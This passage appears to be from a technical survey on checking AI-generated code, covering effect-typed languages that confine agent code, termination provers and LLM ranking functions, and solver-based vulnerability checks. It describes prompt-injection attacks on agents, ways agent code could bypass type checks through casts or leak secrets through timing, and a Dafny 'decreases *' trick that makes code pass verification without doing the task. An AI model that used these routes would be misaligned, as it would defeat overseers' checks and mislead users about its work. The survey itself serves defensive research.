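Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, use the same compiler but put the request to the model inside the program. A programmer might write

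`agent[Int]("subtract 50 and return the new balance")`

where `Int` is the type of result required. This call is a *hole* in the program. When the run reaches it, the model writes code to fill it, and the compiler checks that code as though the programmer had typed it there. The code can use only the variables and functions in scope at that point, so the scope determines its permissions. If the scope contains no network capability, instructions hidden in a web page can't make the generated code use the network.

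The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. Suppose the model answers the request above with one line that subtracts 50 from `balance` and a second that returns a sentence instead of an integer. In LACUNA neither line runs, so a balance of 100 stays at 100, whereas a language that checks types only at run time could subtract the 50 before reaching the error.

A function of type `String ->{io} String` can also fail the check here if the generated code returns it from the block that provides `io`, because the function would carry `io` out of the block. The code may read a file inside the block and return its text, but it may not return a function that would read files later.

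LACUNA has no soundness proof of its own and relies on the Scala compiler. Zhao and colleagues tested it on about 400 small combinations of existing and generated code, all of which behaved as expected. In their version of AgentDojo, 8 of 1,898 attacks succeeded. They note that an attacker can still steer the model into misusing a capability the task needs, and that programmers make this easier when they leave too much in scope.

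The effect on task scores was much worse than in TACIT's experiments. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0 per cent of 392 τ²-bench tasks, against 90.0 per cent with standard tool calls. This 14-point gap is large, and it was 22 points on the shop tasks, though Zhao and colleagues describe the result as "on par". Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 29.1 per cent, against 33.2 per cent with standard tool calls. The compiler rejected 3.2 per cent of Gemini's code on the shop tasks and 89 per cent on the telecoms tasks. The models and settings may explain part of the difference from TACIT, since Zhao and colleagues ran each task once with the models' reasoning switched off.

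### ETAS and the order of effects

A capture set lists the effects that code may have but not their order. An agent might, for example, be allowed to change a repository only after asking a person for approval. ETAS, Tan and colleagues' new language, can express this requirement. A function's heading lists its effects, as in `![Approval.request, Repo.apply]`, and a separate rule, `Approval.request >> Repo.apply`, requires a request for approval before any change.

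The compiler works out the possible orders of requests and compares them with the rule. If every order obeys the rule, the compiler has proved that it holds for all runs. If every order breaks the rule, the compiler rejects the program. If only some orders obey it, the compiler accepts the program but adds a *monitor*, a small state machine that checks each request at run time and stops the program before a violation.

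For a dry run, a developer can install a *handler* that intercepts the request to change the repository and does nothing. A standard effect system would then remove the change from the function's list of effects, because the request no longer reaches the outside world. ETAS keeps a record of the request, so requesting an unapproved change breaks the rule even in a dry run.

The approval rule requires only that a program request approval before making changes. One request covers any number of later changes, and a program satisfies the rule even if the user refuses and it requests the change anyway. The program must therefore check the user's answer, and the *host*, the software that carries out the effects, must check at run time whether the user has consented to this particular patch.

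Tan and colleagues give written proofs for a core version of ETAS. Besides type soundness, they prove that the effects carried out by the host stay within the declared list, that no run breaks its ordering rule, and that a handler cannot hide a request. The proofs assume that the host performs no effects beyond those represented in the language, and they do not cover the compiler. In tests on six small programs, the compiler accepted the two valid ones and rejected the four faulty ones. Their coding agent also behaved as expected in ten scenarios, but the model's replies were scripted, so the tests did not show how the system would perform with a live model under attack.

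### The trusted parts of the Scala guarantee

The proofs for Scala also concern core languages. *What's in the Box* (2025) contains a machine-checked proof that capture checking is type-sound and that capabilities cannot leave their scope. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that the purity TACIT promises for agent code needs a further proof. Two papers from July 2026 make partial progress, with proofs checked in Lean. *System Capybara* (2026) proves for one core language that a well-typed program performs only the effects its type authorises, and *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) proves effect safety for another. The Scala compiler, TACIT's library and the runtime remain part of the trusted base.

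In full Scala, an agent could defeat the check by casting `String ->{io} String` to `String -> String`, much as a cast turned text into a `number` in TypeScript. TACIT therefore compiles agent code in *safe mode*. Mazur's *Scala 3.8.3 is now available!* introduces this mode as an experimental subset of the language for agent-generated or untrusted code. It bans unchecked casts and reflection, among other features. LACUNA does not require safe mode, but Zhao and colleagues recommend it because otherwise generated code that holds no capability can still use reflection or start other programs.

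Safe mode also blocks calls to library code unless that code was compiled in safe mode or is marked `@assumeSafe`. The compiler does not verify that marked code is safe. Scala's *Safe Mode* gives the example of a cache that stores a function's earlier results in hidden memory. The cache breaks the rules, but its effects are invisible from outside, and the programmer who adds the mark is responsible for ensuring that they are.

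The `chat` function relies on such a promise. Its type lists no capability, so a pure function may call it on classified text. If an administrator connected `chat` to a cloud service by mistake, the contract would leave the machine and the compiler would still treat the calling function as pure. The TACIT code shared by all tasks, including `chat` and the `Classified` wrapper, is about 1,000 lines of Scala.

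All the agent's effects must also go through the checked interface. TACIT checks only the Scala programs that an agent submits, so an agent that also has an unrestricted command line can bypass it. Even within TACIT, an agent may be allowed to run outside programs such as `git`. The types do not describe what those programs do, so the only protection is the list of permitted commands. Odersky and colleagues recommend keeping this list short and adding a sandbox.

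### Misused permissions and timing

A program can stay within its permissions and still do harm. A TACIT folder capability lets a program delete any file in the folder. *Safe Scala an introduction*, an article from VirtusLab, a software company that works on Scala, describes an agent that is asked to clean up some photos and permanently deletes them all. The effect check would accept that program, because the user has allowed it to delete files there. TACIT's library checks at run time that each file is inside the permitted folder, but it can't check whether the user wanted to keep it. A wrapper that requires the user to confirm each deletion would help, but only if the user reads each prompt before confirming.

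Effect checking also doesn't prevent leaks through timing. The agent could pass `map` a pure function that finishes at once if the contract's first letter is A and otherwise runs for ten seconds. It can't see the result, but it can observe how long the program took, which reveals one bit of the secret. An agent could repeat this with a different question each time, and at seven bits a character, a 20-character key would take 140 calls. Odersky and colleagues explicitly exclude leaks through timing and through whether a program terminates. Their experiments looked for secrets only in the agent's output, so they would not have detected such a leak.

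Zhao and colleagues treat slow and endless programs as outside the scope of LACUNA's type system. They use time limits to restrict the resources these programs use, but do not discuss them as a way to leak data through timing. Tan and colleagues do not discuss timing. ETAS has a larger gap in preventing leaks, because it tracks which operations a program requests and in what order, but not which data the program passes between them.

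Exceptions, the errors that interrupt a running program, can carry information too. Scala does not track them in types, since almost any code can cause one, for example by dividing by zero. TACIT instead catches them at run time and hides the error message if the program was handling classified data at the time.

### How much code the checks cover

Very little existing software is written in a language with this kind of effect checking. Odersky and colleagues describe Scala 3 as the only production-ready language that tracks capabilities in its types, and Scala's documentation calls capture checking "highly experimental and unstable". Models have therefore seen few examples in training. Zhao and colleagues suspect that their models had trouble partly because Scala code of any kind is scarce compared with Python. Even less code exists in ETAS, and Tan and colleagues' own 7,671-line coding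 agent makes up a large share of it.

This matters less for agents than for most software, because agents write new code for each task. The agent can stay in any language, and developers need only provide typed versions of its tools, which took a few hundred lines each for the airline and the shop. Converting existing Scala code also appears practical. *What's in the Box* reports that Scala's standard collections library, about 30,000 lines, needed only small changes to work with capture checking. Python libraries would need typed wrappers, and the compiler would accept the code behind those wrappers without checking it.

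## Termination analysis of C programs

A pure function in TACIT cannot write a file or send data, but it can loop forever and still pass the effect check. The version of `largest` without the line `i = i + 1` can do the same. To exclude such programs, a checker must prove *termination*, meaning that every run ends, whatever the input. Much of the published evidence concerns C, because the annual software verification competition, SV-COMP, maintains a large public collection of C programs with known answers.

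### Ranking functions

The usual way to prove termination is to find a ranking function, such as n − i for the loop in `largest`. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes three common kinds. A *single* ranking function assigns one integer to each state of the program. The integer must be at least 0 whenever a pass through the loop begins, and every pass must lower it. An integer that keeps falling eventually goes below 0, so the loop must stop. Fractions would not work, because the sequence 1, ½, ¼ and so on falls for ever but stays positive.

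One of their examples needs more than this:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x - y
    y = y + 1
```

The variables x and y can start as any integers. If y starts below 0, x grows at first. But y rises by 1 on every pass, and once it is positive, x falls by at least 1 each time, so the loop always stops.

No single *linear* function f = ax + by + c can prove that this loop terminates. One pass replaces x with x − y and y with y + 1, which lowers f by ay − b. That amount must be positive for every y, but it is negative for y far enough below 0 if a is positive, and for large y if a is negative. So a must be 0, which means b must be negative. But then f = by + c drops below 0 for large y, even though x may still be positive and the loop still running.

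A *multiphase* ranking function is a list of functions that are active one at a time. On each pass through the loop, the active function must be at least 0 at the start and lower at the end, and every function earlier in the list must be negative both before and after the pass. When the last function becomes negative, the loop condition must be false.

The pair (−y, x) works for this loop. While y is 0 or less, −y is active and falls by 1 on each pass, and x may do anything. When y reaches 1, −y becomes negative and stays negative, because y only grows. From then on x is active and falls by y on each pass. Once x is negative, the condition x > 0 is false. Starting from x = 5 and y = −2, the loop stops after seven passes:

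| Passes completed | x | y | −y | Active on the next pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −2 | 2 | −y |
| 1 | 7 | −1 | 1 | −y |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | −y |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | −1 | x |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | −2 | x |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | −3 | x |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | −4 | x |
| 7 | −2 | 5 | −5 | none: the loop has stopped |

A *lexicographic* ranking function is also a list, but it works like alphabetical order. All its functions must be at least 0 when a pass begins. Each pass must lower one of them and leave the earlier ones unchanged, but the later ones may change freely. For the same loop, we can use the pair (g, x), where g is 1 − y when y ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise. In the run above, g takes the values 3, 2, 1 and then 0, and x falls on every pass that begins with g at 0. Lexicographic functions suit nested loops, where the inner counter resets each time the outer one changes.

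Any deterministic loop that terminates has a single ranking function, the number of iterations remaining. This seldom helps in finding a proof, because the obvious way to compute that number is to run the loop. Conventional tools therefore choose a template, such as ax + by + c or a pair of such expressions, and solve for the coefficients. If no function of that form works, the tool cannot prove termination, even if the loop does terminate.

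The argument also treats x and y as mathematical integers, which have no maximum. This can make a termination proof wrong on a real machine. For example, with 32-bit unsigned integers, the loop `for (i = 0; i <= n; i++)` never ends if n is 4,294,967,295, the largest such integer, because i returns to 0 after reaching n. If overflow is ignored, the function n − i seems to prove that the loop always stops. Metta, Karmarkar and colleagues (2024), in *A shallow dive into the depths of non-termination checking for C programs*, name the assumption that integers never overflow as one reason leading tools give wrong answers on real programs.

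### Proofs of non-termination

A tool's failure to find a ranking function does not prove that a program runs for ever. The simplest proof of non-termination is a state that repeats. Metta and colleagues give an example that includes this loop:

```
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) {
    if (i == 2) i = -1;
}
```

The loop's first three passes begin with i equal to 0, 1 and 2. The third pass sets i to −1, and the increment brings it back to 0. Nothing else has changed, so the program is back in its starting state and the loop can repeat forever.

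Metta and colleagues use this idea in PROTON, which won the competition's termination category in 2024. The tool adds code that saves the program's variables on one freely chosen loop pass, and an assertion that no later pass has the same values. A *bounded model checker* then searches every possible run, up to a fixed number of loop passes, for one that breaks the assertion. *PROTON* describes the 2024 entry, in which the search stopped at 1,000 passes or after two minutes. A broken assertion proves that the program can run forever. If the assertion holds, the tool has proved only that no state repeats within the bound. Every endless run must eventually repeat a state because a computer's memory is finite, but a 64-bit counter takes 2⁶⁴ steps to return to its starting value.

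Programs in the competition can also read arbitrary values while they run, and they count as terminating only if they stop for every possible sequence of values. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) reports that Mistral Large 3 got this wrong for a program with a loop that ended when an arbitrary true-or-false value was true. The model answered that the program terminates because the value can be true at any point, but the value can also be false every time. Even if the value came from tossing a fair coin, so that the loop would stop with probability 1, the correct answer under the competition's rules would still be "does not terminate".

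### Language models on the competition's tasks

Sultan and colleagues gave five language models all 2,328 valid termination tasks from the 2025 competition. About two thirds of the programs terminate. When a model answered that a program does not terminate, it also had to supply a *witness*, the looping path that the competition requires as evidence. The model gave the witness as a graph of program states and transitions, and UAutomizer, a tool from the University of Freiburg, checked it.

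The competition gives 2 points for a correct "terminates" and deducts 32 for a wrong one, so answering "terminates" gains points on average only if the answer is right more than 94 per cent of the time. A correct "does not terminate" receives 1 point if the witness passes the check and nothing if it fails, while a wrong one loses 16.

To avoid these penalties, Sultan and colleagues took ten answers from a model for each task. They kept the verdict if all the definite answers agreed and recorded "unknown" if they did not. The maximum score was 4,079.

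| Model or tool | Score with one answer | Score with ten answers that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 3,685 | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| UAutomizer | 3,334 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| AProVE | 2,219 | – |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

With voting, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have placed second and third, just behind PROTON. Voting helped the weaker models most because their answers disagreed more often, so they avoided more penalties. GPT-5's ten answers disagreed on only 3 per cent of tasks.

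The competition gives its four termination subcategories equal weight, so these scores are not shares of programs solved. The smallest subcategory has 34 tasks and the largest about 1,800, so a task in the smallest counts more than fifty times as much as one in the largest. The average also obscures differences between types of program. GPT-5 made almost no mistakes on simple programs with loops, arrays or recursion, but failed on 15 per cent of multi-threaded programs, in which several parts run at the same time.

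The models were much worse at producing witnesses than at giving verdicts. Of the non-terminating programs that GPT-5 identified correctly, only 41.4 per cent came with a witness that passed the check, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figure was 40.7 per cent. All of GPT-5's witnesses had the right format, so the failures came from the paths they described. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the competition accepts a witness if any of several checkers confirms it and Sultan and colleagues used only one. Longer programs also seem to be harder. Programs for which GPT-5's witness failed were about twice as long on average as those for which it passed, and on 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a correct witness in 80 per cent of attempts.

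Sultan and colleagues also tried a simpler form of evidence, a condition on the inputs that make the program run for ever. One of their examples is equivalent to this loop:

```
while y > 0:
    if x < 0: y = -x - 1
    else:     y = y - 1
```

The loop runs forever when x < −1 and y > 0. If x is −2, for instance, y becomes 1 on the first pass and stays there. If x is −1, y becomes 0 and the loop stops. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly the right condition in 87 per cent of attempts on the 40 short programs, and in 77 per cent on 40 others whose conditions involved products and squares. An SMT solver compared each answer with a condition that a person had written beforehand. This check can't be used on a new program if nobody has yet worked out the right condition for it.

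The same problem affects every "terminates" verdict in the study, because the models gave no ranking function or other argument with it. They still earned full points because the competition doesn't require such an argument. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, explain that evidence for termination was still being trialled in 2026 and did not affect the score. Even the winning tool, PROTON, does not prove all its verdicts. According to Sultan and colleagues, it falls back on another tool's termination check, which *VeriFuzz 1.4* describes as "unsound, but high confidence". One phase of that check does prove termination, by showing that no loop can run for more than k passes, for some small k.

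The competition's organisers can score a guess because they already know the answer, but a user who is told that a new program terminates cannot tell whether the guess is correct. Ten matching answers make a mistake less likely, but a model that mishandles arbitrary values may repeat the same mistake in all ten. By contrast, a tool can check a ranking function against the program, whoever proposed it.

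The conventional tools also have large gaps. SV-COMP (2026) lists PROTON as the winner again, with 3,368 points out of 3,734, followed by UAutomizer with 2,616 and AProVE with 2,077. But on 215 termination tasks from Linux device drivers, in a different category, UAutomizer scored 201 out of 257 and PROTON only 37. PROTON may have scored low because its method for finding repeated states, at least in 2024, did not support arrays or pointers to structures, which are common in driver code.

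### RAINFALL

The models in Sultan and colleagues' study date from 2025 or earlier. Li and colleagues tested newer ones and required a proof. In their system, RAINFALL, a language model proposes a ranking function and a conventional tool checks it.

RAINFALL marks four places in a C program for the model to fill in. Before the loop, the model declares extra variables to hold the value of the ranking function. It adds code to save the old value at the start of the loop body and compute the new one at the end. In the fourth place, it asserts that the old value was at least 0, that the new value is lower, and that the loop condition is false if the new value is negative. Longer versions cover multiphase and lexicographic ranking functions. The assertions turn a question about endless runs into one about single passes through the loop, which ordinary verification tools handle much better.

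Three checks follow, and the loop with x and y shows why each is necessary. In the first example, the model changes `x = x - y` to `x = x - 1` and gives a correct ranking function for the altered program. RAINFALL compares the two programs' structure and rejects the answer. In the second, the assertions do not require x to decrease once y is positive, so they would also hold for a program in which x grows forever. A check for missing conditions catches this. In the third, the model generates (−y, x − 2), which has the right form, but at x = 1 and y = 1 both values are −1 while the loop is still running. UAutomizer finds this counterexample, RAINFALL sends it back to the model, and the model corrects the pair to (−y, x).

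Using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of 358 programs (93 per cent). PROTON 2.1 proved 311, UAutomizer 283 and AProVE 282. RAINFALL and PROTON together proved 346. LOOPY, an earlier system that also uses a language model to generate ranking functions, proved 314 with the same model.

Most of the gain came from combining a strong model with a checker. RAINFALL proved 302 programs with the model's first answer and another 31 after feedback from the checks. A simpler version, in which the model supplied only a ranking function and the system wrote the assertions, proved 326. PROTON 2.1's small fine-tuned model proved only 15 on its own.

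Li and colleagues compared five models on one of the two test suites, which has 170 programs. GPT-5.5 proved 163, DeepSeek 161 and Claude Opus 4.7 160. The average cost per program was 9 cents for GPT-5.5, 1.5 cents for DeepSeek and 29 cents for Claude. GPT-5.5 and PROTON together proved 169.

Some of DeepSeek's failures came from the checker. For five of the nine programs it failed on, DeepSeek proposed ranking functions that UAutomizer could not verify within 60 seconds. With a ten-minute limit, UAutomizer verified three of them. Conventional tools can also fail when a simple ranking function exists. For one program, RAINFALL found the single linear function N − x + 4 − 4z, while AProVE ran out of time and UAutomizer ran out of memory.

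Every test program had a single loop. Li and colleagues say that programs with several or nested loops can be reduced to single loops, but they leave this to future work. They also ignore integer overflow, so the proofs would not catch the faulty `i <= n` loop above. Every program was already known to terminate, and RAINFALL can only return "terminates" or "unknown", so it cannot confirm that a program runs for ever. Some programs appear in both suites and count twice in the total of 358. The programs are public, so the models may have seen them in training. That could inflate the success rate, but it would not make an individual proof wrong, because UAutomizer checks each one. The proofs depend on UAutomizer and RAINFALL's own two checks being correct.

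### Termination checks in Dafny and Lean

RAINFALL works on C programs that contain no termination argument. Dafny and Lean require one before they accept a program. In Dafny the programmer writes it in a `decreases` clause. The tool can often guess a suitable quantity from the loop condition. For `while i < n` it tries n − i, which works for `largest`. For `while x > 0` it tries x, which fails in the loop with x and y because x can rise. The programmer then has to supply the lexicographic pair:

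```
while x > 0
  decreases (if y <= 0 then 1 - y else 0), x
{
  x := x - y;
  y := y + 1;
}
```

Dafny uses an SMT solver to check that every loop iteration decreases the pair. Its standard integers have no maximum, so overflow cannot invalidate this proof.

Lean programmers mostly write recursive functions, which call themselves, instead of loops. Lean accepts such a function at once if each call works on a smaller piece of the input, such as the rest of a list. Otherwise, Lean needs a quantity that decreases with every call and a proof that it decreases. The programmer can state the quantity after the keyword `termination_by`, but Lean can often find both the quantity and the proof by itself.

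Lean's logic depends on this rule because a function's definition becomes an equation that proofs can use. Suppose we define f(n) as f(n) + 1. A call to f would never finish. If Lean accepted the definition as an equation, we could subtract f(n) from both sides to get 0 = 1, and then prove any statement.

Dafny and Lean both let programmers opt out of the termination check. In Dafny, they can write `decreases *` on a loop or method, and every method that calls a marked method must be marked too. Dafny does not allow this for the mathematical functions used in specifications, for the same reason as Lean. In Lean, programmers can put the keyword `partial` before a definition. Lean still compiles and runs the function but hides its body from proofs, so nobody can prove anything about the result beyond its type.

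Dafny does still check the postcondition of a method marked `decreases *`, but only for partial correctness. The following method satisfies the full postcondition of `largest`:

```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures 0 <= r < a.Length
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[r]
  decreases *
{
  while true
    decreases *
  { }
}
```

After any loop, the checker may assume that the loop condition is false, because otherwise the loop would still be running. Here the condition is `true`, so the checker assumes a contradiction, from which every statement follows. The method would also satisfy a postcondition that required r to equal both 7 and 8. This reasoning is sound, because partial correctness concerns only runs that finish. Without the two `decreases *` marks, Dafny would reject the method. Anyone who receives Dafny code from a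 model should therefore search for that mark before relying on a postcondition, and then check for other ways the code could pass verification without solving the task.

Even a complete termination proof sets no useful time limit. A loop that counts down from 2⁶⁴ has an obvious ranking function, but at a billion passes a second it would run for about 585 years. A single ranking function at least limits the number of passes, since an integer that starts at 100 and never begins a pass below 0 allows at most 101. A lexicographic function gives no such limit directly, because the later values can jump to any size whenever an earlier one falls. The Ackermann function, a standard example from the theory of computation, shows how bad this can be:

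```
A(0, n) = n + 1
A(m, 0) = A(m - 1, 1)
A(m, n) = A(m - 1, A(m, n - 1))
```

The last line applies when m and n are both positive. Every recursive call lowers the pair (m, n) in lexicographic order, so the function terminates for all natural numbers, and Dafny can verify this from the clause `decreases m, n`. But A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, and the definition reaches that number by adding 1 at a time, so no computer could finish the calculation.

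### Endless loops in real code

An unintended infinite loop can be a security vulnerability. A bug in OpenSSL, the widely used encryption library, made its square-root calculation loop forever on invalid parameters, so an attacker could hang a secure connection remotely. Metta and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers collected 445 non-termination bugs from open-source projects on GitHub and turned 56 of them into test programs. Leading termination tools were much less accurate on these programs than on the usual benchmarks.

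Size is one obstacle. Many tools, including AProVE, need a complete program and cannot analyse a library by itself. Vanegue, Villard and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Termination Proving*, present a tool, Pulse∞, that analyses one function at a time and stores a summary to use wherever other code calls that function. It looks for a repeated state, but it keeps only the facts that affect whether the loop continues. In this example y changes on every pass:

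```
int x = 1, y = 0;
while (x) y++;
```

Pulse∞ ignores y and sees that x = 1 holds again after each pass, so it reports an endless loop.

Vanegue and colleagues ran Pulse∞ on more than 100 million lines of C, C++ and Hack, Meta's variant of PHP. It analysed the 26 million lines of the Linux kernel in under 11 minutes. They published detailed results for 23 open-source projects with 50 million lines in total. Pulse∞ gave 287 warnings, of which 39 were bugs and 36 were intentional infinite loops.

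In the multimedia program MP4Box, for example, a loop reads the points of a drawing and advances by one, two or three places, depending on which of four types the point is. If a file contains a point of any other type, the loop never advances past it. In libpng, which reads PNG images, a function calls itself again whenever the system interrupts it, with no limit on the number of attempts. Vanegue and colleagues recommend a counter that allows only a few retries, which is also a ranking function.

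Just over 200 of the warnings, about seven in ten, were false alarms. The theory behind Pulse∞ guarantees none only if the tool's assumptions about code it cannot see are right. For example, a loop may stop because of a value that an outside library returns. Results were better for endless recursion in Meta's own Hack code, where the tool checks changes before programmers merge them. In a few weeks it stopped tens of faulty functions with almost no false alarms.

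The absence of a warning from Pulse∞ does not prove termination. By default, it follows each loop for only three passes. On OpenSSL, it produced 12 warnings with this default and 27 when it followed loops for 20 passes.

The 36 intentional loops show that termination is the wrong requirement for some programs. One common pattern was a thread that takes events from a queue and waits whenever the queue is empty. A web server's main loop works similarly, and the server would be faulty if that loop ended. Its users need a response to every request. In Dafny, a programmer can put `decreases *` on the main loop and the method that contains it, and still prove that the code for handling each request terminates.

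## Solver-based vulnerability checks on generated code

A user can check a C program for many common security flaws without writing a specification, just as they can check whether it terminates. Whatever its purpose, a program should never write past the end of an array, dereference a null pointer or let a signed integer overflow. The designers of a checker can therefore build these rules into the tool, and the user supplies only the code. This suits code written by language models, which rarely comes with a specification. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, ran such a checker on 3,500 generated programs and reported flaws in more than half.

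### A size calculation as a formula

Suppose a model writes C code to store n records of 16 bytes each, where n is an unsigned 32-bit integer:

```
record *buf = malloc(n * 16);
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) buf[i] = read_record();
```

The function `malloc` reserves a given number of bytes. C calculates n × 16 in 32 bits here, so it keeps only the remainder after division by 2³² (4,294,967,296). If n is 268,435,457, the true product is 4,294,967,312 and the remainder is 16. The program reserves room for one 16-byte record and then tries to write 268,435,457 of them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory.

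Blain and Noiseux's checker, COBALT, first searches the program's text for suspicious patterns, such as a multiplication inside `malloc` with no test of n before it. It then expresses the fault as a formula for Z3, a widely used SMT solver. For 16-byte records the formula is n × 16 < n, which is false for every natural number but can be true if the product wraps round. In the solver's input language it looks like this:

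```
(declare-const n (_ BitVec 32))
(assert (bvult (bvmul n #x00000010) n))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The first line lets n be any 32-bit value. The second requires n times 16 (10 in hexadecimal) to be less than n, where `bvmul` keeps only the low 32 bits of the product. Z3 returns `sat` (satisfiable) and a value of n that makes the formula true, such as 268,435,457.

This answer proves that the fragment goes wrong for that n. The rest of the program may still prevent the error, for example if every caller rejects any n above 1,000. COBALT's formula would not include that limit, because it leaves n unconstrained.

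The formula can also misrepresent the program's arithmetic. Blain and Noiseux found the pattern `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` in all seven models. On most current computers, `sizeof` gives a 64-bit number, so C widens a 32-bit n to 64 bits before multiplying, and the product cannot wrap if n is positive. If the formula uses 32-bit arithmetic, the solver proves a flaw that the compiled program does not have. Programmers sometimes widen a number deliberately to prevent wrapping. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a packet parser that converts a 32-bit count to 64 bits before multiplying it by 4 and comparing the result with the packet's length.

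Now suppose the program returns early if n is greater than 268,435,455. Adding this limit to the formula makes Z3 return `unsat`, because no value of n both passes the check and makes the size calculation wrap. This proves only that the calculation cannot wrap. The formula does not cover the loop, so Z3 would still return `unsat` if the loop condition were `i <= n` and the program wrote one record too many. The solver can also return `unknown`, as termination provers do. COBALT labels a program "clean" without calling the solver if its text matches none of the patterns, so that label is weaker than `unsat`.

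### Vulnerability rates and self-review

Blain and Noiseux, the founders of Cobalt AI, were testing their own product, COBALT. They wrote 500 prompts for security-sensitive tasks, such as reading n integers from a file into a new array, and gave them to seven models, none of which was among the strongest at the time. COBALT flagged 55.8 per cent of the programs overall, from 48.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's to 62.4 per cent of GPT-4o's. The rate was 87 per cent for integer arithmetic, 67 for memory allocation, 56 for input handling, 44 for authentication and 25 for cryptography.

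Z3 produced a satisfying value for only 1,055 findings, so at most 30 per cent of the programs have one. At least 46 per cent of the flagged programs were identified by a pattern match alone. Blain and Noiseux also tried to exploit seven of the flaws and succeeded with six: four memory errors in C, one weak password hash and one SQL injection, in which text typed by a user changes a database query. They wrote the test harnesses themselves, so a crash shows that the fragment can fail when called with a bad value, but not that the original program would ever fail this way.

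Further tests used an older set of 250 programs, from 50 prompts and five models. Telling the models to write secure code and guard against integer overflow lowered the share of flagged programs only from 64.8 to 60.8 per cent. The models did better when reviewing their own programs, recognising 70 of the 89 for which Z3 had found a value that would trigger a flaw. Mistral Large got all 17 of its programs right, and GPT-4o got 12 of 18. But Blain and Noiseux report no such test on programs without a flaw, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100 per cent.

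### False alarms and missed flaws in ordinary analysers

Blain and Noiseux also ran six ordinary static analysers on the older set. Most of these search for known dangerous patterns or trace data through the program, without solving equations about the program's numeric values.

| Tool | Programs examined | Programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| COBALT, all findings | 250 | 162 |
| COBALT, findings with a value from Z3 | 250 | 90 |
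| Semgrep | 250 | 16 |
| Bandit | 163 (Python) | 5 |
| Cppcheck | 87 (C) | 0 |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 87 (C) | 0 |
| FlawFinder | 87 (C) | 4 |
| CodeQL | 90 (those with a value from Z3) | 0 |

The six tools together flagged only 2 of the 90 programs for which Z3 had found a value, both because of a risky text function elsewhere in the code. Blain and Noiseux conclude that the tools missed 97.8 per cent of proven vulnerabilities, which is right only if all 90 are real. A tool is correct not to flag a multiplication that cannot wrap in 64 bits. Of the 90 programs, 22 are in Python, whose ordinary integers never overflow, and the paper does not explain what Z3 proved about them. CodeQL's overflow check also requires a path from an untrusted source to the calculation, and a short function written for a prompt may not contain one.

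Human review in other studies shows that ordinary analysers miss real flaws. *SecDrift* (2026) examined six types of flaw that Semgrep and Bandit had not found in generated code, with two of its authors checking 15 programs for each type. They judged 14 of 15 programs vulnerable to cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in another user's browser, and found weak cryptography in 7 of the 15 checked for it.

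False alarms are also a serious problem. In *Memoir* (2026), CodeQL gave 865 warnings on 120 Java projects, and manual checks found that about 96 per cent of them were false. A common cause, according to *QASecClaw* (2026), is that the tool detects a dangerous operation but not the earlier code that made its input safe.

### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checkers, which PROTON uses to find repeated states, reduce false alarms by including that earlier code. Such a tool translates a whole function or program into one formula. Let I(s₀) mean that s₀ is a possible starting state, T(s, s′) that one step of the program leads from s to s′, and φ(s) that nothing forbidden happens in s. The formula for k steps is

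I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬φ(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sₖ)).

A solution to the formula is a complete run from the start of the code to the forbidden event. If an earlier test in the code rules the event out, the formula has no solution.

To handle a loop, the tool copies its body a fixed number of times. In this example n can be any integer:

```
int a[3];
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] = 0;
```

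With one, two or three copies of the loop body, the checker finds no fault, because the writes to a[0], a[1] and a[2] are all valid. The fourth copy writes to a[3], which does not exist, and the solver finds that this happens when n = 4. A check limited to three copies would therefore accept this faulty code. To prevent this, the tool can add an *unwinding assertion*, which requires the loop to have ended after the last copy. With three copies the assertion fails, because n may be 4, and the user learns that the bound is too low. If the assertion holds, the proof covers every run.

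The best-known use of this method on generated code is the FormAI series. For *The FormAI Dataset*, Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write 112,000 C programs and checked them with ESBMC, a bounded model checker, allowing one pass through each loop and 30 seconds per program. ESBMC found a violation in 54 per cent of the programs it processed. They labelled the programs that passed "NOT VULNERABLE up to bound k", with k equal to 1, so the array example above would have received that label.

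For the second version, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024) removed the bound in *How secure is AI-generated Code*. They used *k-induction*, which checks the first k steps and then tries to prove that any k fault-free steps are followed by another fault-free step. On a trial set of 1,000 programs, ESBMC cleared 538 with a bound of one pass, but only 416 with no bound and a limit of 500 seconds. In the full set of 310,531 programs from nine models, it found violations in 62.07 per cent and proved 8.27 per cent free of the faults it looks for. It timed out on another 26.99 per cent and failed on the rest.

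The 62 per cent figure includes many faults that few programmers would call vulnerabilities. One example program asks the user for two numbers and adds them, and ESBMC correctly reports that the sum can overflow. It also reports a buffer overflow for each call to `scanf("%d", ...)`, although such a call writes a single integer into a variable of the right size. Reports about `scanf` make up 28 per cent of all violations, but some of these are real faults, where a program reads text of any length into a fixed-size buffer. ESBMC cannot detect SQL injection or weak cryptography, so even the 8.27 per cent may be insecure. The generated programs also exposed 17 bugs in ESBMC itself. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the tool's development, the flaws in generated code resemble those in human-written code.

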